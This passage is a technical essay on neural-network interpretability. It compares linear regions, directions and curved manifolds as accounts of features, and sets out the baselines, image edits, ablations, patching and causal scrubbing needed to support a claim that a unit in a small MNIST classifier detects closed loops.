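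They then averaged 200 interpolations for each layer. In the lower layers, the density rose around the halfway point, which they attribute to blends that no longer resemble typical activations. In the later layers, the density was lower and the curve flatter. If boundaries mainly marked the border between two classes, there should be a clear peak in the later layers, where same-class and different-class pairs differed most. The experiments are therefore better evidence that overall density differs between the two kinds of pairs than that the extra boundaries occur at a particular location.

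### Clusters and scaled activations

Black and colleagues looked for regions with one meaning by clustering the hidden activations of InceptionV1 and of GPT2-small, a language model. Most clusters had a recognizable theme, such as one type of animal. Clustering also worked in GPT2-small when they recorded only whether each unit was on or off, so the activation pattern preserves much of the meaning.

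This is weak evidence for regions over directions, because the clusters used whole activation vectors. They show that similar inputs produce similar activations, which both views imply. The prediction concerns what happens along a single direction with mixed meanings. The same researchers extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT2-small with a standard factorization method and found that each had largely one meaning. They concluded that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions in a layer.

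For the prediction about scaling, they multiplied an activation vector $h$ in inception3a by a factor $s$. In the next layer, a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ then switches at

$$s^* = -\frac{b}{w\cdot h} .$$

If $h$ is scaled by $s$, a unit with $w\cdot h = 4$ and $b = -2$ switches at $s = 0.5$. When biases are smaller than the weighted sums, most switches therefore happen as the vector shrinks. This matches the observed peak in density about halfway between the original vector and zero. The peak also appeared for random vectors, but not in the untrained network.

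As the vector grew, it crossed fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed many times. This can happen because the class can change inside a region, as it can on a path between two images. Boundaries therefore seem to mark only the lower limit of the range over which a direction keeps its meaning.

### The case for directions

Every ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, even an untrained one with random weights, so the existence of these regions can't explain what a network has learned. A description in terms of regions is useful only if training has arranged them in a meaningful way and describing that arrangement makes the network easier to understand.

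Researchers can look for meaningful directions without assuming that the network is linear. A purely linear layer can only recombine the directions it receives, so a network needs its ReLUs to build new features. Researchers can look for directions before and after a layer of ReLUs, then work out how the layer turns one set into the other. The linear regions are part of this mechanism, but the explanation doesn't have to be in terms of them.

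Black and colleagues largely accept this. They present regions as a modification of the directions view, not a replacement, and the two descriptions are identical within a region. They think the modification is needed because different combinations of features push different units over their thresholds, so the effect of a direction can depend on what else is in the input. They concede that regions may add relatively little if networks turn out to use mostly linear representations.

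How much scaling matters also depends on the network. Without biases, scaling an input up or down never turns a unit on or off, so the input's direction alone determines its region. Many language models also rescale their activations before each layer, which makes it difficult to store a feature in the activations' overall size. A small digit classifier usually has biases and doesn't rescale its activations, so scale could matter more there.

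The most practical advantage of directions is that they can be combined. Suppose a digit can have any combination of ten independent properties, such as a thick stroke, a slant or a closed loop. Ten directions are enough to describe every digit, but using a separate group of regions for each combination would take $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ groups. Black and colleagues recognized this problem in their clustering, which assigns each input to exactly one cluster. They suggested looking for combinable components in the activation patterns, but they had not yet done so and said they were not sure whether the benefits of the polytope lens outweighed its drawbacks.

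### Merging the regions of digit classifiers

Even in simple networks trained on MNIST, fewer than 1% of the training images share a linear region with another image, so describing a network region by region would be impractical if each region mattered separately. Sattelberg and colleagues tested how much the regions differ by replacing their linear maps with a small number of averages.

They calculated the map at each of the 60,000 training images, sorted the parts belonging to each digit's logit into $k$ clusters, and averaged each cluster. For each test image, they calculated the network's map, replaced each digit's part with the nearest average, and chose the digit with the highest resulting logit. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly.

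| Maps per digit | Fully connected, 128 units | Small convolutional | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |

The fully connected network is the most relevant to small classifiers. With one map per digit, it becomes an ordinary linear classifier with 86.8% accuracy. Ten maps per digit recover more than half of the remaining gap. Inception does no better than guessing with one map per digit, but with ten it is more accurate than the original fully connected network. Simplifying ResNet works much less well. In the 2023 version of the paper, Sattelberg and colleagues also describe the small convolutional networks as hard to simplify, since these needed 10,000 clusters to beat the original fully connected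 network.

These figures don't mean that ten maps per digit could replace the network, because the original network still has to process each test image to determine which averages to use. Ten choices for each of ten digits give ten billion possible combinations, so the choice itself may carry much of the information about the digit. The single-map result avoids this problem because there is nothing to choose. The paper also warns that MNIST is a nearly linear dataset, so the maps may be more alike than they would be for harder images.

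Merging is therefore evidence against treating every region as a separate unit, but we would expect it if the natural units are groups of regions with similar maps. It also suggests that many boundaries have little effect on the classification.

### When more regions mean less nonlinearity

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* makes a similar point about paths. Its measure of nonlinearity, called absolute deviation, is the area between a logit profile and the straight line joining its ends, multiplied by the length of the path:

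$$\lVert x_1-x_0\rVert\int_0^1 \big|\,f(x(t)) - (1-t)\,f(x_0) - t\,f(x_1)\,\big|\,dt .$$

In the earlier two-pixel example, the area is about 0.24 and the deviation is about 0.33. Adding 100 hidden units with tiny outgoing weights could add up to 100 switches in the same layer without noticeably changing either number.

In ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, the density of linear regions rose steadily with network width. But once the networks were wide enough to fit all the training labels, the deviation fell along with the error on test images. The widest networks had the most regions but computed a smoother function between the images. In other experiments, the deviation was lower when training included altered copies of the images and higher when more labels were wrong.

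Unlike the earlier ratio for logit profiles, the deviation isn't divided by the total change in the logit, so it can rise between checkpoints simply because the logits have grown.

Together with the merging results, this makes boundary density a less reliable sign of a semantic border. In a small classifier, weighting each ReLU switch by how much it changes the slope of the output would solve much of this problem.

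### Stable regions in language models

Some networks have larger regions that are easier to connect with meaning. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated between two text prompts. They took the activations after the first layer at the last word of each prompt and blended them in 50 steps. They then passed each blend through the rest of the model and measured how far the final activations had moved.

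In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, researchers interpolated between two prompts that differed only in their last word, "very" in one and "in" in the other. The output barely changed near either end of the path between the prompts and jumped in between. The researchers call the flat parts stable regions, and others call them activation plateaus. When the last words were "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a steady rate instead.

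Janiak and colleagues suggest that similar prompts lie within the same stable region. But they divided each curve by its total change, so a straight curve shows that the change was even, not that it was small. Randomly initialized models also produced nearly straight curves. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became steeper as training progressed and were steeper in larger models. The jumps therefore result from training, whereas linear regions exist even without it.

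To compare the two kinds of region, they examined the gates in the model's last layer. The gates are smooth relatives of ReLUs, so the sign of a gate's input corresponds to a ReLU being on or off. Hundreds or thousands of gates typically had inputs with different signs at the two ends of a path, although the output seemed to jump only once. A stable region thus appears to be much larger than a linear region, though they describe their evidence about size as indirect.

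The count also doesn't show where on the path the gates changed sign. If they all changed during the jump, the plateaus could contain few boundaries. In later experiments on GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer language model, boundaries were moderately denser at the jump than elsewhere.

In the same experiments, holding the outputs of the model's fully connected parts constant along the path removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention layers, which move information between words, had little effect. Each additional layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. A plausible explanation is that each layer stretches the middle of the path more than the ends, and these effects multiply. If every layer stretched the middle twice as much as the ends, the difference would be eightfold after three layers and about a thousandfold after ten.

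Digit classifiers contain the same kind of layers, so they can produce the same effect. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found peaks at the border between two digits that were more pronounced in deeper layers, and these may be a mild form of it. But a small classifier with two or three hidden layers has little opportunity to build up a sharp jump. The evidence from language models also comes from blends of hidden activations, and from training on billions of words rather than the first few epochs on images. It is important to look for plateaus in a classifier's logits or hidden layers, not in its probabilities.

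### Curved structures as a third candidate

Regions and directions may both be parts of larger curved structures. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many features lie along curves or curved surfaces in the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the days of the week form a loop, and temperatures, ages and colours also form smooth shapes. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this research took place, also describes an addition mechanism in the same model that uses circular representations of numbers.

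Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of a few points, each from a different curved structure. If every structure is a straight ray from zero, this reduces to the usual picture of features as directions. If a structure is a loop, the feature is the position around the loop. The loop needs at least two directions as coordinates, but none of them is the feature by itself.

ReLUs can each cover part of such a loop. If $\theta$ is the angle giving the position on the loop, a unit with preactivation $\cos(\theta-\varphi) - 0.5$ is on for the 120° centred on $\varphi$. Several units with different centres divide the loop into stretches, and their activation pattern shows which stretch an input is in. On this view, a linear region marks a small part of a feature, and a unit switching on or off shows only that the input has moved from one part to the next.

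Bhalla and colleagues found something similar in sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. On artificial data, the directions either served as shared coordinates for a whole curve or each covered a small stretch of it. On real activations, they did a mixture of both. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one direction responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but a reader can't tell from either one that the two directions belong to a single scale. Goodfire still considers directions useful for breaking activations into parts.

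There is some evidence that the models use these curves. When the researchers moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's next words changed smoothly. This is consistent with the jumps between unrelated prompts, since neighbouring values on one scale are much more alike than unrelated prompts are. The researchers also say that they use "manifold", the mathematical term for such a smooth shape, partly in hope, because no one has shown that real activations meet the strict definition.

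Whether small digit classifiers develop curved features is an open question, but handwriting does vary continuously, for example in slant and thickness. Pixel blends are a poor way to look for curved features, because the blend halfway between a 1 that leans left and a 1 that leans right is a faint X rather than an upright 1. A series of images in which the stroke rotates would follow the change in slant, and researchers could use it to test whether different units switch on for different angles.

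### What regions would have to add

Descriptions in terms of regions and of directions can differ only across regions. Suppose a researcher has found a direction $v$ in a hidden layer, and let $A_r$ be the linear map from that layer to the logits in region $r$. As long as no later unit switches, a step of size $\delta$ along the direction changes the logits by

$$\delta\,A_r v .$$

Someone who knows only the direction $v$ must predict the same average effect for every image. Knowing the region improves the prediction only if $A_r v$ varies between regions. A useful description must also capture that variation with a manageable number of groups. Giving every image its own map would predict each small step perfectly, but the researcher would have 60,000 maps to interpret.

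Once the last hidden layer's activations are known, its regions add nothing to the prediction. No ReLUs follow this layer, so $A_r$ is the matrix of output weights and is the same for every image. In a network with one hidden layer, this layer is the whole hidden representation. In deeper networks, the effect of a direction in an earlier layer depends on which later units are on, so regions could make a difference there.

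The answer could also change during training. Nakkiran and colleagues found that much of a digit network's early success resembles that of a linear classifier. If the network's maps are also nearly uniform at that stage, one averaged map per digit should almost match its accuracy during the first few hundred steps, and matching it later should take more maps. Repeating the merging experiment at closely spaced checkpoints would show when, if ever, knowing the region starts to help predict what a small classifier will do.

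## Which controls and interventions a claim about a feature needs

Suppose a researcher measures a small MNIST classifier along paths from 3s to 8s and finds a unit that turns on along most of them, usually near the middle, where the left-hand strokes of the 8 fade in. The researcher concludes that, by step 200, this unit detects the closed loop that separates an 8 from a 3. But these measurements don't show that the unit responds to closure, that the network relies on the unit, or that training produced its response.

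### Rival explanations for the same switch

A toy version of the upper loop shows the problem. Let $T$, $R$, $B$ and $L$ be the brightness of its top, right, bottom and left strokes, each between 0 and 1, and let $E$ be the brightness of a tail outside the loop. The 3 has $T=R=B=1$ and $L=E=0$. On the path to the 8, only the left stroke changes, so $L=t$.

| Unit | Preactivation | 8 with a gap at the top | 3 with a tail added |
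|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | $T+R+B+L-3.5$ | off | off |
| Left stroke | $L-0.5$ | on | off |
| Total ink | $T+R+B+L+E-3.5$ | off | on |
| Tail | $L+3E-0.5$ | on | on |

Along the path, all four preactivations equal $t-0.5$. With the same outgoing weights, the units would have identical switches, kinks and contributions, and more paths of this kind would not distinguish them. The tail unit responds mainly to something that stays constant along the path. The two edited images in the last columns are enough to tell all four units apart.

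Even the loop unit is barely a loop detector. It stays off for a closed loop at 80% brightness, because the input to its ReLU, $3.2-3.5$, is negative, and it would miss a loop drawn elsewhere in the image.

At step 200, the left-stroke unit is the most likely of the four. Early in training, units tend to move towards differences between class averages, and the average 8 is brighter than the average 3 where the left strokes usually are. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a linear classifier explains most of a network's early success. A researcher who claims to have found a loop detector this early therefore needs evidence that the unit isn't just matching a simple template.

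The blend's loss of contrast near the midpoint is another possible explanation. A first-layer unit can switch only once on a straight path, so fading can only shift where it switches. Fading can affect deeper units more, because each first-layer unit's output at the midpoint is at most the average of its outputs for the two digits. A second-layer unit with a positive bias and negative incoming weights can therefore turn on for the blends even though it is off for both real images. Checking the unit's output on both real images reveals this. Rescaling the blends to the digits' original norm then shows whether the lost contrast or the overlay of two digits is responsible.

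Choosing paths more carefully can rule out some rival explanations without any editing. For example, pairs of images with equal total ink rule out a unit that responds only to total ink. A path from an open-topped 4 to a 9 closes a loop with a top stroke instead of a left one. A unit that detects loops should turn on along this path, while one that detects left strokes should already be on at the start.

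### Whether training produced the switch

An untrained network also has units that switch between 3s and 8s, and searching through all of them will turn up some that look meaningful. If a random unit has a 2% chance of turning on along at least 70% of the paths, the chance of finding at least one such unit among 128 independent units is $1-0.98^{128}$, or about 92%. A fair comparison uses the best unit in the trained network and the best unit in an untrained one, each found by the same search.

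*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists interpretability methods that produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Its title comes from a similar mistake in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found statistically significant brain activity because they had not corrected for testing many locations at once.

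One of its experiments shows why chance is too easy a baseline. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer. But when the researchers also trained probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model gave results statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies.

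The same test works for the supposed loop detector. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of 3-to-8 paths on which the selected unit turns on. The researcher repeats the whole search in $B$ untrained networks and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of untrained networks that reach } T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1} .$$

If none of 20 untrained networks reaches the trained unit's score, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two do, $p$ is 3/21, or about 0.14. A low $p$ is evidence that training mattered, but the trained unit could still be responding to the left stroke.

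Pictures are especially easy to misread. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that mark the pixels a classifier supposedly relies on. It compared maps from trained networks with maps from networks that had random weights or were trained on shuffled labels. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, barely changed with random weights.

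Integrated gradients maps still looked like the original object after several layers had been randomized, although the signs of the pixels' contributions no longer matched those in the original maps. On MNIST, the maps still showed the digit when the network had learned shuffled labels. This matters for path studies because the method multiplies each pixel's change by an average gradient. Between a 3 and an 8, the left-hand strokes change most, so a contribution map may highlight those strokes whatever the network has learned.

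Training on shuffled labels separates the effect of learning the digits from the effect of training on the images. But shuffled labels work poorly as a control at step 200, because a network trained on them has learned very little by then. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. For early training, a researcher could instead put 3s and 8s in one class and leave the other eight classes unchanged. If similar units still appear just as often, the need to separate 8s from 3s probably didn't produce them.

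*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives another reason to design such a task. It found that the results of weight randomization tests depend on the data. When the tests used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Failing one sanity check is therefore evidence about a method on a particular task, and not always a reason to abandon the method.

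Comparing the 3-to-8 paths with other paths of the same length and endpoint norms rules out distance and contrast as explanations for a higher switch count. Choosing the unit on one set of image pairs and testing it on another avoids counting a chance fit to the first set as evidence. Memorization is a smaller concern this early in training, when the network has not yet been trained on most of the training set.

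### Why more paths don't replace more networks

All paths through one network share its weights. If an accident of initialization made a unit sensitive to left strokes, a thousand paths would show the same accident a thousand times. For $M$ networks with $P$ independent paths each, the standard error of an average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{net}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{path}}^2}{MP}} ,$$

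where $\sigma_{\text{net}}$ is the spread between networks and $\sigma_{\text{path}}$ the spread between paths within a network. Suppose the best unit turns on along 70% of paths on average, with a spread of 10 percentage points between networks. The spread between individual yes-or-no results is then about 46 points. With 1,000 paths through one network, the standard error is about 10 points. With 100 paths through each of ten networks, it is 3.5, for the same number of paths. Treating the 1,000 paths as independent evidence about training in general would give a misleading 1.4.

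Özkan and Hirsch measured the spread across their combinations of network and data split, which avoided the mistake of counting individual paths as independent replicates.

A claim about "this unit" also doesn't apply to another network, because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. The claim has to become something like "networks trained this way contain a unit that behaves like this by step 200". Even that may be too strict, because one network might have a single unit that responds to loops while another spreads the same response over three. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared networks trained from different initial weights and found that a few units in one could predict units in another, which suggests that small groups sometimes match better than single units.

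A network's behavior may be more repeatable across training runs than its internal workings. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) found that repeated training produces very different weights, but the networks learn to classify real images in much the same order. An unusual 8 may therefore become recognizable at a similar stage in every run, even if different units are responsible. Equal accuracy doesn't establish that networks behave alike, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) proposes comparing the networks' confidence across many images instead of just counting correct answers.

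The closest evidence about blends is in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues sampled 2,500 points in the plane through each of 500 sets of three CIFAR-10 images and measured how often two separately trained networks predicted the same class. Agreement for ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, was about 80% with Adam and 84% with stochastic gradient descent. For MLP-Mixer, which applies fully connected layers to patches of the image, it was about 67%. Fully connected networks had noticeably more fragmented class regions than the other types.

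Reproducibility also depended on width. Very narrow and very wide versions of ResNet-18 were highly reproducible. But near the width at which the network could just fit its training data, the class regions broke into many small pieces that differed between runs, especially when 20% of the labels were wrong. So a researcher can't assume that a small classifier will be as reproducible as a wide one. These networks were also fully trained, and they could agree on every class without sharing any hidden units.

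*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the length of the change needed to alter an MNIST network's prediction, and found that it varied more across images for one seed than across five seeds for one image. This supports using many images as well as several networks, but the measurement concerns the network's output and gives little evidence about whether a particular unit will recur.

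### Dating the change

Checkpoints saved at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on leave a gap between 128 and 256, which is too wide for a claim about step 200. A researcher could add a checkpoint every ten steps from 100 to 300. The unit should behave the same way at several neighbouring checkpoints, because a boundary close to an image can move back and forth across it.

The order of events also matters. If the network already separates 3s from 8s at step 60 and the unit changes at step 150, the unit can't explain the initial success. It may still help the network classify difficult digits, but that is a different claim.

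### Changing the image

To test whether closure matters, the researcher has to change it while leaving other properties alone. Erasing a few pixels from the top of an 8's upper loop opens the loop without touching the left stroke, and adding the same amount of ink elsewhere keeps the total constant. If the unit turns off for most 8s with a gap, but stays on when the researcher erases an equally long piece of a stroke outside the loop, closure becomes a much better explanation.

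An experiment should vary the position of the gap to distinguish the toy loop unit, which turns off for a gap at any of its four strokes, from the left-stroke unit, which reacts only to a gap on the left. Digits with shifted loops would test whether a unit's response depends on the loop being in a fixed position.

*Morpho-MNIST* (2018) provides controlled edits that thin digits by about 70% or thicken them by about 100%, and most of the results look plausible. Thickening a 3 adds ink but should not activate a loop detector. However, it can close a narrow gap and create a loop, so each edited image needs checking.

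These edits test what the unit responds to. They don't show that the network uses that response, because every other unit also receives the edited image.

### Changing the unit

The simplest way to test whether the network uses the unit is to remove it and see whether the network confuses more 8s with 3s. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes three ways to remove a unit. Zero ablation sets the unit's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to the average over the data, and resampling ablation replaces it with the unit's output for another, randomly chosen image. Redwood Research prefers resampling because it keeps the unit's outputs in their usual range while removing their connection to the current image.

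Replacing a unit's output with its mean can give a different result from replacing it with zero. If a unit outputs 0 for every image of a 3 and 2 for every image of an 8, its mean over equal numbers of both is 1, which it outputs for neither digit. Zero is a more natural replacement for a ReLU unit that is off for 3s, but it may be unusual for a unit that is normally on.

The effect of intervening on a unit in the last hidden layer is easy to calculate for the logits, because the unit's weights to them are fixed, but the experiment still shows how many predictions change.

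Activation patching replaces a unit's output with its output for a different image. Here the researcher runs the network on the 3 but gives the unit the value it had at the other end of the path, for the 8. If $g$ is the logit for 8 minus the logit for 3, the share of the gap that the unit transfers is

$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g(0)}{g(1)-g(0)} .$$

Suppose $g$ is −4 for the 3 and 6 for the 8, and patching the unit raises $g$ from −4 to −3. The unit then transfers 10% of the difference, which is too little to call it the feature that separates the digits. The test should also include the reverse patch, from the 3 into the 8, because its effect may differ in size. Geiger (2025) covers patching and causal scrubbing in a single theory of causal abstraction, which concerns when a simple causal description accurately represents a more complicated system.

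To test whether the unit's learning mattered, the researcher can reset its incoming weights and bias to their initial values and leave the rest of the step-200 network unchanged. If the network then confuses more 8s with 3s, the changes to that unit contributed to the network's performance. Resetting only the direction of the weight vector, while keeping its new length, separates the effect of the change in direction from the effect of the change in length.

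This test is easiest to interpret in the first layer, where the unit receives the same pixels as at the start of training. In a deeper layer, the old weights receive activations that have changed since then. Performance may fall because of this mismatch, even if the unit had learned nothing relevant to loops.

### When another unit covers for the missing one

A unit can be important even if removing it doesn't change the prediction. Suppose two units are on for an 8 and off for a 3. When on, each adds 3 to $g$, and everything else contributes −2. For the 8, $g = 4$. Removing either unit alone lowers $g$ to 1, so the network still predicts 8. Removing both lowers it to −2, and the prediction changes to 3.

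Patching can reveal a unit's effect even when removing that unit leaves the prediction unchanged. For the 3, both units are off and $g = -2$. Turning on one of them raises $g$ to 1 and changes the prediction to 8. Recording the logits as well as the predictions would also have shown the effect of removing one unit.

Removing a redundant unit from an earlier layer can leave even the logits unchanged. If the sum of the redundant units' outputs is $s$, later units can compute $s-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, which is 1 whether $s$ is 1 or 2. Removing one of two units that each output 1 would then have no effect.

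*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* analyses a similar example with two copies of the same signal, either of which is enough to produce the output. An explanation that includes only one copy reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, whichever copy it includes. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't determine which is right. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, or adding interventions that distinguish between them.

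Units may be redundant early in training because many of them may turn towards the same direction. A researcher should look for units that switch at nearby points on many paths, remove them as a group, and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size and similar total contribution to the output. This control is needed because removing enough units will damage any network.

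### A digit classifier with a hidden rule

A puzzle by Stephen Casper shows how several of these tests work together. He published a convolutional network trained to sort MNIST images into two classes by a secret rule, along with a few hints, including a picture of a 1. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out the rule, and Casper confirmed it.

They found two groups among the 200 units in a late layer. One group of 48 responded to images resembling the 1 in the hint, and another group of 31 responded to its inverse, with dark and bright pixels exchanged. The remaining 121 seemed to do nothing useful. If $c$ is the picture of the 1, the rule depends on the score

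$$x\cdot\big(c-\tfrac12\big) = x\cdot c - \tfrac12\sum_i x_i .$$

Images with a high or low score belong to class 1, and those in between belong to class 0. This rule matched the network's answers on 96.2% of images.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tried to disprove their explanation by removing the detectors. Setting the units to zero gave misleading results. Zero wasn't the normal resting value of the inverse-1 detectors, so the network classified almost every image as a 1. They instead set each unit to its lowest value in the data. For images more like the inverse, removing the inverse-1 detectors reduced accuracy to about 50%, while removing the 1-detectors barely changed it. For images more like the 1, the pattern was reversed. This is much stronger evidence than an overall drop in accuracy, because the hypothesis predicted which images each removal would affect.

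Finally, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used causal scrubbing. A hypothesis about a network implies that some activations are interchangeable, and causal scrubbing tests this by swapping all of them at random and measuring how much of the network's behaviour stays the same. They replaced the activations of the supposedly useless units with activations from random images. They replaced each inactive detector's value with one from another image that should leave it inactive, and each active detector's value with one from an image with a similar score. About 93 to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same, so the explanation accounted for most of its behaviour but not all.

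To test the supposed loop detector, the researcher would swap the unit's activations among images whose upper loop is closed, and separately among images where it is open. If the unit carries only information about whether the loop is closed, the network should still separate 8s from 3s. The researcher should also swap the activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, because otherwise other units could compensate for any information lost in the first swap.

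But if nearly every image with a closed upper loop also has a left stroke, a left-stroke hypothesis would allow almost the same exchanges and pass almost as well. Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis. Casper's puzzle has a similar ambiguity because its score includes half the total ink. A rule based mainly on ink would agree with the correct rule on many digits, so the most informative images are those on which the two disagree. For the loop and left-stroke hypotheses, those are the edited 8s that have a left stroke but a gap elsewhere in the upper loop.

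The puzzle also had advantages that an ordinary study lacks: a simple rule, a hint towards it, and an author who could confirm the answer. The network was already trained, so the solution doesn't show when its detectors formed.

### Matching claims to evidence

For the 3-to-8 example, the evidence needed depends on the exact claim. There is a separate dispute about whether features should be attributed to individual units at all.

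| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At step 200, this unit turns on along most of these paths from a 3 to an 8 | Paths alone |
| On these paths, the unit switches before the predicted class changes | Paths alone |
| Training made such switches more common than the images' geometry would | Controls: untrained networks, matched paths and held-out pairs |
| Learning to separate 3s from 8s makes such units more common | Controls: shuffled labels or a task that merges the two digits, with several seeds |
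| Networks trained this way usually contain such a unit by step 200 | Controls: several seeds and closely spaced checkpoints |
| The unit responds to closure, not to ink or the left stroke | Intervention: edit the image |
| The network uses the unit to separate 8s from 3s | Intervention: remove and patch the unit, alone and with similar units |
| The unit's own learning contributed to that separation | Intervention: restore its earlier weights |
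| The unit detects every closed loop, however someone draws it | Out of reach: no finite set of edits covers every drawing |
| Loop detection is the only correct explanation of how the network separates the digits | Out of reach: other explanations may fit every test |
| Image classifiers in general learn loops this early | Out of reach for a study of small MNIST networks |
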